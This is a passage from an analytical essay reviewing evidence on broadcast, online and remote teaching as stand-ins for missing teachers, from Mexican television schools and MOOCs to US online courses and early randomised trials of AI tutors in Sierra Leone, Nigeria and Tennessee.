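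China ran a much larger scheme that brought recorded lectures to rural schools. In *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, Bianchi, Lu and Song (2022) compared people who had been at school before the scheme reached their area with those who were there afterwards, much as Fabregas and Navarro-Sola did in Mexico. According to Borghesan and Vasey's summary, the scheme raised skills by 0.18 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Chinese, seven to ten years after pupils had used it. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola report that it also brought substantial benefits in the labour market. Such lasting effects are rare in education research, where gains often fade within a year or two. But the scheme gave schools digital equipment as well as lectures, and the areas that got it first may have differed from the rest, so the Chinese result is weaker evidence than Ghana's about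 the lectures themselves.

The results from Nicaragua, Ghana and China make the Mexican ones more believable. Researchers using different methods in very different countries all found that pupils in poor rural schools learned more mathematics with broadcast lessons. In every case a teacher stayed in the room, and the schools' ordinary lessons were often poor.

### A stopgap that became permanent

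Mexico started the telesecundarias, its television schools, more than half a century ago because it was short of teachers, and they are still running. In 1993 it made lower secondary education compulsory, so the government had to provide it everywhere. It opened many more telesecundarias because they were cheap and needed few teachers. By 2016 they made up 48 per cent of the country's lower secondary schools. Three quarters of their pupils live in areas that the government classes as highly or very highly marginalised, compared with less than 30 per cent of pupils in ordinary schools.

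Conditions in telesecundarias have often been bad. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola report that in 2001 an estimated 40 per cent of the classroom teachers lacked formal training for the role. In many schools a single teacher covered several grades. Some had no electricity, textbooks or television signal, and without a signal students had no access to specialist teaching.

Critics in Mexico have long regarded telesecundarias as second-rate. According to Borghesan and Vasey, this is the main view in the Mexican media, and a 2001 study by Santos supported it by showing that telesecundaria pupils scored lower than others. Borghesan and Vasey reply that the study did not account for these pupils' poverty, and on test scores their case is stronger than the critics'. In their sample, 62 per cent of telesecundaria pupils came from families receiving cash transfers for the poor, against 15 per cent in ordinary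 schools. They calculate that if every pupil went to an ordinary school, the gap between urban and rural pupils would be 128 per cent larger in mathematics and 43 per cent larger in Spanish.

The critics have a stronger case when they ask why rural children should have to choose between a television and an absent teacher. Borghesan and Vasey compared telesecundarias with Mexico's existing ordinary schools, including those where teachers were often absent. A village school with reliable specialist teachers might do better than either, but at a higher cost. A cheaper school that satisfies the law may also reduce the pressure on a government to recruit such teachers, though neither study tested this.

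The case for a telesecundaria also depends on when and where it opens. In a farming village in 1982, the alternative was usually to leave school at 12, and the long-run gains in schooling and earnings make a good case for opening one even with a poorly trained teacher. By the 1990s only 29 per cent of municipalities had no ordinary secondary school, and some telesecundarias were opening in or near towns, where they may have drawn pupils away from ordinary schools. Gains among children who would otherwise have had no school do not justify keeping a telesecundaria in a town that could hire specialist teachers. Borghesan and Vasey's results are more relevant there. They favour the telesecundaria, but they compare it only with the ordinary schools of 2008 and only after one year.

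## MOOCs at San José State University and in Indian colleges

Mexico opened telesecundarias because few specialist teachers would move to its villages. California's public colleges could have hired more teachers in 2013, but they lacked the money. They had cut their teaching, and students could not get places in required courses. PPIC (2013), a policy institute in San Francisco, reported that community colleges lost $1.5 billion between 2007–08 and 2011–12 and cut staff, especially instructors. They offered 21 per cent fewer courses in the academic year and 60 per cent fewer in the summer. The California Legislature's *Student instruction* (2013), a bill better known as SB 520, put the average waiting list at more than 7,000 students per college.

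The bill's sponsor, Senator Darrell Steinberg, wanted public universities to give credit for online courses, including some from private companies, when their own courses were full. Governor Jerry Brown proposed about $37 million for more online classes. The California Senate Committee on Education's *Bill Analysis* (2013) questioned whether the state should require partnerships with private companies in such a new field. It also cited a study of nearly 500,000 course enrolments in Washington State, in which students who took more online courses were less likely to earn a degree. The pattern was strongest among black, male and younger students and those with low grades. Steinberg dropped the bill in July. His spokesman told the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2013) that the colleges were starting online programmes of their own.

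### Three courses in the spring of 2013

San José State University had by then tried the idea with Udacity, a Silicon Valley company whose chief executive, Sebastian Thrun, was one of the best-known promoters of MOOCs. But about 90 per cent of students dropped out of open MOOCs, and Thrun already did not consider them a "viable model for education", according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State program to offer entry-level subjects online* (2013).

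The pilot therefore limited each course to about 100 students and added human help. San José professors wrote the lessons, and students watched videos and worked through problem sets on Udacity's platform. Udacity's support staff answered questions by online chat and phoned students who fell behind. Students could also book a video call with their professor. The three courses were remedial algebra, college algebra and elementary statistics. Each was advertised at $150, though Thrun later wrote that a Gates Foundation gift had made the spring courses free.

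Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013), in *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, evaluated the pilot with the university. Of the 274 students who enrolled, they analysed 213. They left out 25 during data cleaning, including some who had taken two courses or never started, and another 36 who withdrew or did not finish. Of the 213, 71 passed with a C or better, or 33.3 per cent. If the 36 count as not passing, the rate falls to

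71 / (213 + 36) = 28.5 per cent.

| Course | San José students online | Outsiders online | San José students in classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 29.8% (14 of 47) | 17.6% (6 of 34) | 34–54% (students repeating the course, springs of 2004–2009) |
| College algebra | 50.0% (8 of 16) | 11.9% (5 of 42) | 52–76% (2010–2013) |
| Elementary statistics | 54.3% (19 of 35) | 48.7% (19 of 39) | 71–80% (2010–2013) |

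The first press reports made the remedial course look much worse than this. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, compared a pass rate of 29 per cent online with 80 per cent in the classroom. But all 47 San José students in the online course had already failed remedial maths. Among students who repeated the course in a classroom, the average pass rate over the six springs was about 45 per cent, so a fairer estimate of the gap is about 15 points rather than 50.

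After 2009, San José State had also stopped teaching remedial algebra in the spring to save money. Without Udacity, these students would have had to take it at a community college or wait. Phil Hill, an educational technology consultant, therefore argued in *SJSU research report confirms MOOCs are online courses* (Hill, 2013) that the right comparison might be with no course at all. By that standard, the 14 who passed were a gain. But that is a low standard for a university that could have paid a lecturer to teach the course, and the 33 who failed had spent a semester on it.

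The college algebra figures cover too few students to support a strong conclusion. Of the 16 San José students, 8 passed, and 12 would have passed at that spring's classroom rate of 76 per cent, a gap of four students. The gap in statistics is harder to dismiss, since 19 of the 35 passed and about 26 would have at the classroom rate. Students who choose an online course may differ from those who don't, but nothing suggests that this group was unusually weak.

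Many of the outsiders started at a serious disadvantage. One high school, where 79 per cent of pupils were economically disadvantaged, supplied 44 of the 115, including more than half of those in college algebra. Many of its pupils had no computer at home. According to The Hechinger Report, they shared a computer lab with the rest of a school of 700. They studied together with no instructor in the room until the school assigned someone. Udacity's support staff thought many of them were not ready for the courses, and estimated that about half of the words the staff typed to students went to five people.

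A different experiment at San José State had looked much more successful. In the autumn of 2012, a lecturer used MOOC material from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) only as a supplement to his own circuits course, and the pass rate rose from 59 to 91 per cent, according to The Hechinger Report. This was one class with no randomly chosen comparison group, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

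### Better results in the summer

San José State suspended the Udacity courses in July, after the spring results. The summer courses were already running, and their pass rates seemed to vindicate Thrun. The Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State online experiment sees better results* reports that the pass rate rose from 50.5 to 83 per cent in statistics and from 25.4 to 72.6 per cent in college algebra. In remedial algebra it rose only from 24 to nearly 30 per cent.

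The students had changed far more than the courses. The company reported in Thrun's *Update on our SJSU Plus Summer Pilot* that 53 per cent of the 2,091 summer students already had a degree or other college qualification, and 4 per cent had a doctorate. Only 11 per cent were enrolled at a California State University campus. The results of graduates who take elementary statistics out of interest don't show how first-year students who cannot get into the class would do. Hill was right to object on his blog, e-Literate, that the groups were too different to compare their pass rates.

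The university also made it easier to drop a course, and the share of students who stayed to the end fell from 83 to 60 per cent. This raises a pass rate that counts only those who stay. In the spring, about nine in ten statistics students stayed. If the summer average of 60 per cent held for statistics too, then out of every 100 students who started,

0.90 × 50.5 = 45 passed in the spring and 0.60 × 83 = 50 in the summer.

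On this rough estimate, a rise of more than 30 points shrinks to about 5, with much better-prepared students.

The courses improved in some ways. Staff rewrote many lessons, added hints and warned students earlier when they fell behind. The professors also had more time for students because they were no longer writing the course as they taught it. Woodhead, Brown and colleagues (2017) later compared the Udacity versions of statistics and psychology with classroom courses and redesigned online ones in *An Examination of the Outcomes of a Brief and Innovative Partnership*. The first Udacity versions had the worst results, while the redesigned online courses had pass rates similar to those in classrooms. Unfinished courses and poor support are therefore likelier causes of the trouble in the spring than online teaching itself.

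A company that supplies a course can also raise its pass rate by making the course easier, without teaching students more. Cay Horstmann, who designed the summer programming course, told the Los Angeles Times that he and his colleagues sometimes had to resist Udacity's attempts to oversimplify the material and hand out answers so that students would not get frustrated. Horstmann liked the course and wanted it to continue, which makes his complaint more believable.

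### Work submitted and the chance of passing

In the spring data, passing was most clearly linked to submitting problem sets. Among students who submitted fewer than the median number, 11 of 106 passed, compared with 60 of the other 107. Firmin and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for several characteristics at once, and found that each additional problem set was associated with about a third higher odds of passing. If one student had a 25 per cent chance of passing, an otherwise similar student who submitted one more problem set would have a chance of about 31 per cent. Gender, age and coming from the partner high school added little once the model included students' work. The researchers concluded that effort "trumps" every other variable they tested.

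The pattern is useful for prediction, so a college has good reason to phone a student who submits nothing for two weeks. But it does not show that effort alone made the difference, because the model included no measure of how much mathematics students knew at the start. A student who has forgotten how to factor a polynomial may give up on the second question of a problem set. In that case, weak preparation would cause both the missing work and the failed exam. A student who can use a computer only during lab hours will also submit less, however hard she tries.

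Failing could also have caused the low effort. Thrun wrote that remedial students who failed the first midterm exam failed the whole course, so those students had little reason to keep submitting work.

Among outsiders, those who received more written help from support staff were less likely to pass. Firmin and colleagues suggested that the students furthest behind had asked for the most help, and did not conclude that the help was harmful. They were less careful about their result on effort, which should be interpreted with the same caution.

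The statistics course had weekly deadlines and work that counted towards the grade, and its students completed over half of their problem sets, compared with less than a quarter in the two algebra courses. Support staff thought the deadlines helped students keep up with the work. That is plausible, but the courses also had different students and covered different subjects. The university could have tested whether deadlines helped by setting them for a random half of each algebra class.

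### Late approval and late data

San José State had promised an evaluation from the start, and the president of the faculty union had welcomed this. But the research began after the courses did, because American universities need an ethics committee's approval to study people, and this took several weeks. The survey meant to record students' expectations and experience at the start reached them in the fifth week of teaching. Only about a third replied, successful students were overrepresented, and hardly any of the partner high school's pupils answered. Thrun correctly wrote in November that the experiment had ethics approval, but the approval came too late for the researchers to collect proper information at the beginning.

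The platform data came even later. Udacity recorded each student's logins, videos and problem sets, and its support staff said that they "track everything". Yet Firmin and colleagues waited several months for data that their statistical software could read. Most of it arrived by the end of the semester, and they spent many more weeks correcting it. They had wanted to report on what was working while teachers could still act on it, but they could only explain afterwards why students had failed. They had met similar delays with another online course provider.

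The pilot paid for student support, but students often did not know it existed. In the fifth week, nearly half of survey respondents said they only partly understood what support they could get. One professor did not realise for a long time that Udacity had hired support staff. Another had a single booking for a video call all semester, though she answered hundreds of emails about deadlines and procedures. Students had to use two websites, and some messages went to their spam folders. One student learned nine hours before an exam that she should have registered 72 hours ahead. When surveyed at the end about what should change, 80 per cent of respondents said that more help with the course content was important.

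### Who takes and finishes MOOCs

Ordinary MOOCs did no better at reaching people without access to college. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) examined every course that Harvard and MIT ran on their shared platform, edX, from 2012 to May 2018. The courses drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million learners, and in 52 per cent of registrations the learner never opened the course. A low overall completion rate is unsurprising because many people sign up only to look around, but completion rates did not improve in six years, even among learners who said they intended to finish and those who paid for a certificate.

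Almost all the growth in MOOCs came from the richest countries. In 2013–14, countries that the United Nations rates very high on human development supplied 66 per cent of registrations, and the least developed countries supplied under 2 per cent. By 2018 the main providers were selling online master's degrees, including a business degree for $22,000. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente pointed out that weaker students need advisers and tutors, which may make good online teaching cost about as much as good teaching on campus. If so, colleges would save little money by using MOOCs to teach the students who need the most help.

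### SWAYAM and the shortage of college staff

India's own platform, SWAYAM, has offered free online courses since 2017, and students can count them towards a degree. Rules issued in 2016 by the University Grants Commission, which regulates Indian universities, let colleges use SWAYAM for up to 20 per cent of the courses in a programme each semester, and listed a lack of suitable teaching staff among the permitted reasons. The University Grants Commission (2021) later raised the limit to 40 per cent and removed the reference to staff. Colleges can now choose the courses according to their "academic requirements", so the rules no longer distinguish colleges that cannot find lecturers from those that would rather not pay for them.

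Under the 2021 rules, a professor at one university writes a course, teaches it and assesses the students, who may be enrolled at colleges all over the country. Each course has videos, reading, a discussion forum and self-tests. The student's own college must provide free use of computers and a library, and name a member of staff to guide students from registration to the end of the course. A supervised final exam counts for at least 70 per cent of the mark, and the student's college must accept the credit.

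These rules require a named guide on site and free access to a computer, both of which the San José pilot handled badly or left out. But the guide does not have to know the subject, so a student who cannot follow the lectures may have nobody nearby to ask. The exam is only partly independent, because an outside body runs it but the professor who designed the course remains responsible for the marking.

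The Ministry of Education told parliament that nearly 14 million learners signed up for SWAYAM between 2017 and 2020, when the government had forecast 2.2 million. By July 2026, enrolments had passed 60 million and over 450 universities had adopted the credit transfer rules (Shukla, 2026, *Over 450 universities use SWAYAM framework for credit transfer*).

Universities can adopt the credit transfer rules without giving students credit. Chettri (2026) reports in *415 universities offer SWAYAM, NPTEL online courses, but UGC's credit transfer scheme* that a parliamentary committee said early in 2026 that it was "unclear" how many universities were giving credit. At Kumaun University, 15 to 20 per cent of students took online courses for credit. Mody University reported overall take-up of under 1 per cent, although it had made one course compulsory in its engineering school. Nagaland University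 had no local exam centre. Delhi University, one of the country's largest, did not adopt the scheme after its teachers objected. One of their representatives said that it would affect teachers' workload and that women had suffered most when teaching moved online during the pandemic.

The same committee found that fewer than 4 per cent of enrolled students had completed their courses since 2017, according to a summary of its report in ThePrint's *Less than 4 pc students completed SWAYAM courses since 2017*. As with other MOOCs, the enrolment figure includes people who were only curious. Even 3 per cent of 60 million enrolments would be 1.8 million completed courses, which is a substantial amount of study. The national figure does not separate out students who took a course because their college had nobody to teach it, and their completion rate is the one that matters for a staff shortage.

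Those students in particular may have trouble. The committee heard complaints about outdated material and overcrowded online classes, and teachers complained of poor training and low pay. The committee also cited an Oxfam India estimate that only 4 per cent of students from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups at the bottom of India's social order, had a computer with internet access. Chettri reports that most of the courses are in science and technical subjects and that most are in English or Hindi. A college without a literature lecturer may therefore find no suitable course, and a student who has always studied in Tamil may not be able to follow a course in English or Hindi.

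The committee still recommends that the Commission make all affiliated colleges allow students to earn at least 20 per cent of their credits through SWAYAM, starting in 2026–27, and that accreditors flag colleges that do not comply. It has also asked for at least 500 courses in each of 22 Indian languages by 2028, and for a breakdown of which institutions actually give credit for SWAYAM courses. It would be safer to get that breakdown before expanding the programme.

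Enrolment and completion figures don't measure what students learned. The government already has much of what it needs to measure this, since SWAYAM students sit supervised exams and colleges know which of their posts are vacant. Comparing the marks of students with and without a lecturer on the same exam would at least show whether those without one were falling behind. A randomised trial among colleges that lacked a lecturer could show whether the online course was better than the alternative.

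## Online courses in place of absent teachers in American schools

The staff member who guides an Indian college student through an online course does not have to know the subject. In August 2010, public schools in Miami-Dade County, Florida, tried a similar arrangement with younger students, who spent a regular class period in a computer room taking a course from Florida Virtual School, the state's online school. An adult called a facilitator kept them working and handled technical problems, but did not have to be a teacher.

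Miami-Dade used the computer rooms mainly to meet a legal limit on class sizes, rather than to make up for a shortage of teachers. A 2002 amendment, fully in effect from 2010, capped core high-school classes at 25 pupils but exempted online courses, even those taken at school. According to Bakia, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Implementing Online Learning Labs in Schools and Districts*, the district had spent about $50 million to reach 96.5 per cent compliance and would have needed another $30 million to comply fully. By informal estimates, the computer rooms saved it more than $3.5 million in fines.

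### Miami-Dade's computer rooms

In the first year, 5,461 pupils in 38 high schools took 7,882 half-year courses this way. A January 2011 New York Times report, republished by NDTV, put the number at over 7,000 pupils in 54 schools, some of them for younger children.

Naomi Baptiste expected a teacher in her precalculus class on the first day of her final year, but found only computers and confused classmates. "Over the summer they signed us up for these courses," she said. Most schools had held an orientation, but some pupils and parents said nobody had told them about the change, and others said they had been given no choice. At Miami Beach High, a 15-year-old who had chosen an online economics course said most of the 35 to 40 others in the room had not chosen to be there. A law meant to reduce class sizes had put some pupils in larger classes. The school's assistant principal said the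 rooms were necessary even if pupils struggled, because "there's no way to beat the class-size mandate without it".

Education Next's *Three Things the NY Times Article on Florida Virtual School Missed* pointed out that the courses had certified teachers working online. It conceded that several schools had not tried to tell pupils or parents about the arrangement. Pupils could phone, email or text their online teacher, but first they had to realise that they needed help. The lessons were mostly text, and one pupil told Bakia and colleagues, "Words are not going to explain it to me." Another thought he was doing well because he got good marks for the work he handed in, but his report card showed a low grade because work he had not yet submitted counted as zero.

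Pupils passed 5,469 of the 7,882 half-year courses, or 69 per cent, not counting those they dropped in the first weeks. Boys, pupils from ethnic minorities and pupils from poorer families were less likely to finish. Pupils who finished at least one course scored higher on average in reading and mathematics than those who finished none. Bakia and colleagues had no comparison group, and similar gaps are common in ordinary classes, so these figures do not show whether the computer rooms harmed anyone. By 2012, 44 Florida districts used such rooms. The online school still had no data on whether pupils in these rooms did better than those who studied entirely online, according to Education Week's *Florida Virtual School Incorporates Face-to-Face Learning* (2012).

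The computer rooms did not reduce staffing much, since each facilitator looked after about 150 pupils, as many as a teacher with six classes of 25. Each facilitator cost the district about $80,000 a year, partly because most had moved from jobs in its central office. But one room could take the overflow from more than 50 courses. A school with four pupils too many in Spanish and three too many in history could not hire a teacher for either group, but it could send all seven to the computer room. After the first year, one district leader recommended that no course required for graduation be offered only online.

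### Algebra for advanced pupils

Columbus County, a rural district in North Carolina, used an online course to teach algebra in middle schools that had not offered it. Until 2011, its strongest eighth-graders had ordinary mathematics lessons with some extra work, and took algebra in ninth grade. The district then began putting such students in the online course in eighth grade. They took it in a school computer room, supervised by a local staff member.

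Heissel, in *The relative benefits of live versus online delivery* (2016), used this sudden change to study the course's effect. She had records for nearly 200,000 pupils across the state, of whom 719 took algebra online. She compared the online pupils with similar eighth-graders who took algebra in a classroom and with similar pupils who did so a year later. The online pupils scored 0.28 to 0.31 SD lower than classroom pupils. In Columbus County, pupils in the top fifth of mathematical ability scored 0.30 SD lower than she would have expected, and those in the next fifth scored 0.24 SD lower. Pass rates were roughly the same across the groups, so a district that checked only pass rates could easily have missed the lower scores.

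*Online Algebra Worse for High-Achieving Students, Study Finds* (Herold, 2016) reports that the loss was larger than the gap earlier North Carolina studies had found between a typical teacher and one with weak credentials. Heissel found this troubling because high achievers usually do well whatever happens to them at school. But much of the evidence comes from one district in the first year of a new policy, and the pupils who waited were a year older when they took algebra. The online pupils also finished algebra a year early, which could let them take more advanced mathematics later, a benefit their algebra scores do not reflect.

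REL Northeast and Islands (2011), a federally funded research laboratory, tested online algebra in a randomised trial of 68 mostly rural schools in Maine and Vermont. Half the schools offered the course to eighth-graders who were ready for algebra, and the others kept their usual mathematics lessons. Pupils offered the course scored 5.5 points higher on an algebra test, about 0.4 standard deviations, although only about half of them finished it. Education Week (2012) reported that by tenth grade they were nearly twice as likely to have taken advanced mathematics courses.

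The two studies are compatible because they compared online pupils with different groups. The online pupils in Maine and Vermont naturally knew more algebra than pupils who had mostly not studied it yet, while those in North Carolina knew less than pupils who had studied it with a teacher in the room. If a school cannot otherwise offer algebra in eighth grade, an online course may be worth offering for the head start, even if pupils learn the algebra less well than they would with a teacher in the room. The results do not support replacing an algebra teacher a school already has.

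### Summer courses for pupils who had failed

American high schools also use online courses for credit recovery, in which pupils who failed a course retake it so that they can graduate. Researchers tested this in randomised trials in Chicago and Los Angeles.

*Getting Back on Track* (Heppen, Allensworth and colleagues, 2016) studied 1,224 ninth-graders from 17 Chicago schools who had failed the second half of algebra. A lottery assigned each pupil to retake it online or in a classroom, with 60 hours of lessons over the summer in both versions. The online pupils had a certified mathematics teacher online and a supervising adult in the room, and about half of these adults were also certified mathematics teachers. The online version therefore cost more than the classroom one.

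| Outcome | Online | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and recovered the credit | 66% | 76% |
| Earned a C or better | 31% | 53% |
| Correct answers on an algebra test at the end | 37.5% | 40.2% |
| On track to graduate after two years | 28% | 25% |

Pupils taught by classroom teachers scored 0.19 SD higher on the algebra test than those who took the online course, according to What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Review of the Report "The Struggle to Pass Algebra"* (2017). The test was fairly independent, as its questions came from a national assessment. The classroom teachers may have had an advantage because they could choose what to teach. They spent about half their time on earlier algebra and pre-algebra, which many of the pupils had not mastered and which the test also covered. The online course covered only the second half of algebra, in a fixed order.

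The loss did not last. The two groups had similar mathematics scores in tenth grade, and 47 per cent of each graduated in four years, according to the American Institutes for Research (2017), which ran the trial with the University of Chicago. This is reassuring about online courses, but the low graduation rate is discouraging about both kinds of summer course.

Pupils seem to have done better when the supervising adult helped them with the mathematics. *Getting Back on Track* (Taylor, Clements and colleagues, 2016), a companion study, found that in 15 of 36 online classes the supervising adults spent at least 12 of the 60 hours answering questions about mathematics. In these classes 77 per cent of pupils recovered the credit, the same as in the classroom courses at their schools. In the other online classes only 60 per cent did, compared with 75 per cent in the classroom courses at those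 schools. Since the classroom pass rates were almost equal, the gap between the two groups of online classes was probably not just due to differences between the schools.

However, the researchers did not assign the adults in the room at random, and those adults also decided the final grades. The online pupils earned about 36 per cent of all available points where the adult taught a lot and 35 per cent where the adult taught little, so the adults who taught more may have been more generous markers as well as better teachers. Their pupils scored higher on the tests they attempted, 55 per cent against 47, but attempted fewer.

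Los Angeles ran a similar trial in the summers of 2018 and 2019, with a certified teacher in every online classroom. It included 613 pupils retaking algebra and 1,124 retaking ninth-grade English. *Online Credit Recovery* (Peko-Spicer, Rickles and Clements, 2024) reports that online pupils were less likely to pass than pupils in conventional classes, by 7 percentage points in algebra and 15 in English, but that the two groups' knowledge of the subject did not differ significantly. Four-year graduation rates were also similar, at 73 per cent online and 76 per cent in conventional classes for algebra, and 59 and 61 per cent for English. Teachers in conventional classes can give credit for effort, so the lower online pass rates may partly reflect stricter marking.

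This is good evidence that an online course can do little lasting harm when a trained teacher supervises it. Peko-Spicer and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to pupils working in a computer room with a teaching assistant, which is close to the arrangement in Miami-Dade.

### Full-time online schools

Pupils at full-time online schools usually work at home, with no school employee in the room. Most research on these schools covers charter schools, which receive public money but operate independently of school districts. Families choose online schools for many reasons, so the schools are not mainly an answer to teacher shortages, but their results suggest what can happen when schools provide little in-person supervision.

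CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, compared pupils at these schools with pupils at ordinary public schools who had similar earlier scores and backgrounds. Its 2015 study covered a sector of roughly 200 schools with about 200,000 pupils. Education Week (2015) reported that the online pupils made 180 fewer days of progress a year in mathematics and 72 fewer in reading. CREDO calculated these "days" from gaps of about 0.25 SD in mathematics and 0.10 SD in reading, so the first figure does not mean that the pupils learned no mathematics, although a school year has about 180 days. The loss in mathematics was close to the one Heissel found in North Carolina.

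CREDO's later figures were somewhat better but still poor. *A Closer Look* (Woodworth, Raymond and Lee, 2024) put the annual loss at 124 days in mathematics and 58 in reading. Only one of 135 online schools did significantly better than its comparison group in mathematics, and only two did in reading. The researchers wrote that medical trials with such results would face immediate termination.

Illness, bullying or trouble at home may cause some of the gap, since pupils often move to an online school because of these problems and earlier test scores do not fully capture them. But they are unlikely to explain a loss this large in nearly every school. Woodworth and colleagues also report that more than a third of online pupils made more progress than their matched peers, and treat this as a sign that online schools suit some children. This is weak evidence, because about half the pupils would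 beat their matched peers by chance if the schools had no effect on anyone.

### Paying for pupils who did not take part

The Electronic Classroom of Tomorrow (ECOT) in Ohio was one of the largest full-time online schools in the country. Ohio paid it for each pupil enrolled. In 2016 the state's education department asked for records showing how much time pupils had spent on their lessons. ECOT had claimed payment for about 15,300 full-time pupils in the school year 2015–16, but its log-in and other records supported only about 6,300, or

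6,300 / 15,300 = 41 per cent.

The state ordered ECOT to repay about $60 million for that year, and later about $19 million for the next. The school argued that Ohio law required it only to offer pupils 920 hours of lessons a year, not to show that they had taken part. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument in August 2018, after the school had closed. The state had begun deducting the money from its monthly payments to ECOT, the school had run short of cash, and its sponsor had closed it in January 2018. About 12,000 pupils had to find another school in the middle of the year, and many went to other online schools, whose results in Ohio were also poor.

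Log-in records are a poor measure of learning, because a pupil can read a book offline or leave a lesson open while watching television. But they can show that a pupil is missing. An online school paid by enrolment has a financial reason not to check for absences, which a classroom teacher would notice on the first day.

The Fordham Institute (2016), an education policy organisation, also found poor results in Ohio's online schools. It argued against closing them all and suggested tying their funding to performance, including whether pupils completed their courses. Florida already did something similar. Bakia and colleagues estimated that it paid Florida Virtual School about $880 for each full-year course a pupil passed. This protects the state from paying for absent pupils, but it gives the school a reason to pass weak ones, much as payment by test scores tempted the firm in Texarkana to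 teach the test. A pass can mean little: in the Chicago trial, about two thirds of the online pupils passed, although on average they earned only about a third of the available points. An independent exam would make paying for passes much safer.

### Live remote teachers

Some schools now use live remote teachers, who appear on a screen at a set time and can talk to the whole class. In the Chicago school district's Virtual Academy, about two dozen pupils at an elementary school on the far South Side log in to an algebra class at 10:30 each morning, and nine more join from a school 14 miles away, according to Chalkbeat's *Not every Chicago school offers algebra in middle school* (2023). The scheme is for schools that had not offered algebra before, so, as in Maine and Vermont, most of the pupils would otherwise have had no algebra that year. One teacher can also serve several schools that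 each have too few pupils for a class of their own.

Other districts fill vacant posts with remote teachers hired from private companies such as Elevate K-12, now owned by Fullmind. Elevate's customers probably include the schools that have the most trouble recruiting. States' vacancy figures are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because a district may record a post as filled once a remote teacher takes the class.

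None of the American studies described here tested a live remote teacher in a vacant post. The closest evidence is Ghana's successful trial of live satellite lessons, but each class in that trial also had its own teacher in the room. Elevate K-12, which sells live remote teaching, nevertheless claims that research has settled whether it can work, and that what matters now is doing it well. The company sensibly distinguishes its lessons from emergency teaching during the pandemic and from credit-recovery software, and admits that results depend on the teacher and on how the district uses the service.

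Administrators who hire remote teachers argue that their students would otherwise have had a series of untrained substitutes, not a qualified teacher. Many states let people without teacher training work as substitutes, and a class that gets a new one every few days may learn very little algebra. If the administrators are right about the alternative, a certified teacher on a screen all year is probably an improvement.

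The argument is weaker if the school could have hired one underqualified teacher for the whole year. In North Carolina, students lost more from taking a course online than they usually lose from having a teacher with weak credentials. The comparison is rough because that course was not a live video class, but the result is a reason to keep advertising the post. A district can check the claim about substitutes against its own records by counting how many different adults covered each vacant class in the previous year and how many of them knew the subject.

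A district that hires a remote teacher still needs an adult in the room, who may well be one of the same substitutes. Its choice is then between a substitute who supervises a remote lesson and one who has to teach alone. The Chicago results suggest that the district should still look for a substitute who can answer questions about the mathematics.

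## Trials of AI tutors, 2024 to 2026

A substitute who supervises a remote lesson could also supervise pupils working with an AI tutor, at much lower cost. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, costs a school district about $15 per pupil a year. Researchers have tested AI tutors in randomised trials in schools and universities. In trials lasting several weeks or more, the average effects range from a gain of 0.36 SD to a loss of 0.37 SD, but in nearly all of those trials the pupils also had a teacher.

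### Trials in West African schools

Enrolment in Sierra Leone rose sharply after the country began abolishing school fees in 2018, and qualified teachers remain scarce, particularly in rural areas. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in the country of Guided Learning, a setting in which Google's chatbot Gemini mostly replies with questions and hints. The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

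The pupils' usual mathematics teacher ran the Gemini lessons, introducing the topic, having pupils work in pairs at a tablet or computer, leading a discussion and summing up. Teachers also wrote the questions pupils used to start their conversations with Gemini. Each school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults. A ministry would have to pay for this help if it extended the scheme.

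Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company, wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more than the others, though the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. The researchers equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. This implies that a typical year adds only

0.258 / 1.7 = 0.15 to 0.258 / 1.2 = 0.22 SD,

so the comparison sounds impressive partly because pupils in these countries usually learn so little in a year.

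Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. On the researchers' estimates, a pupil who started one SD above the average gained

0.250 + 0.195 = 0.445 SD,

and a pupil who started one SD below it gained

0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055 SD.

Eighth-graders gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders lost about 0.08 SD. The seventh-grade result is based on only 16 classes, but a ministry should seek an explanation for it before giving Gemini to younger children. The researchers suspect that weak reading limits some pupils' progress, although gains in their data did not vary with pupils' reading scores.

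Some of the benefit may have come through the teachers. In focus groups after the trial, 12 teachers said Gemini had added to their knowledge, and one used it to prepare lesson notes "almost every blessed day". Many taught classes in both groups, so the ordinary lessons may have improved too, which would make the measured gain too small.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of after-school lessons in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Pupils who were offered the sessions gained 0.31 SD on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, compared with pupils who were not. On English alone they gained 0.23 SD, which is the fairer figure because the comparison pupils had no lessons about AI. The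 trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra English lessons with a teacher present.

The largest gain has the same problem. Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, in 11 Ghanaian schools. Two sessions a week at school, on top of ordinary mathematics lessons, raised pupils' growth in mathematics by about 0.36 SD, according to a summary in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

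### Pupils who seldom used the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low's own trial followed about 2,500 pupils at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, a lottery decided which grades would spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo available to help. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools already included practice software.

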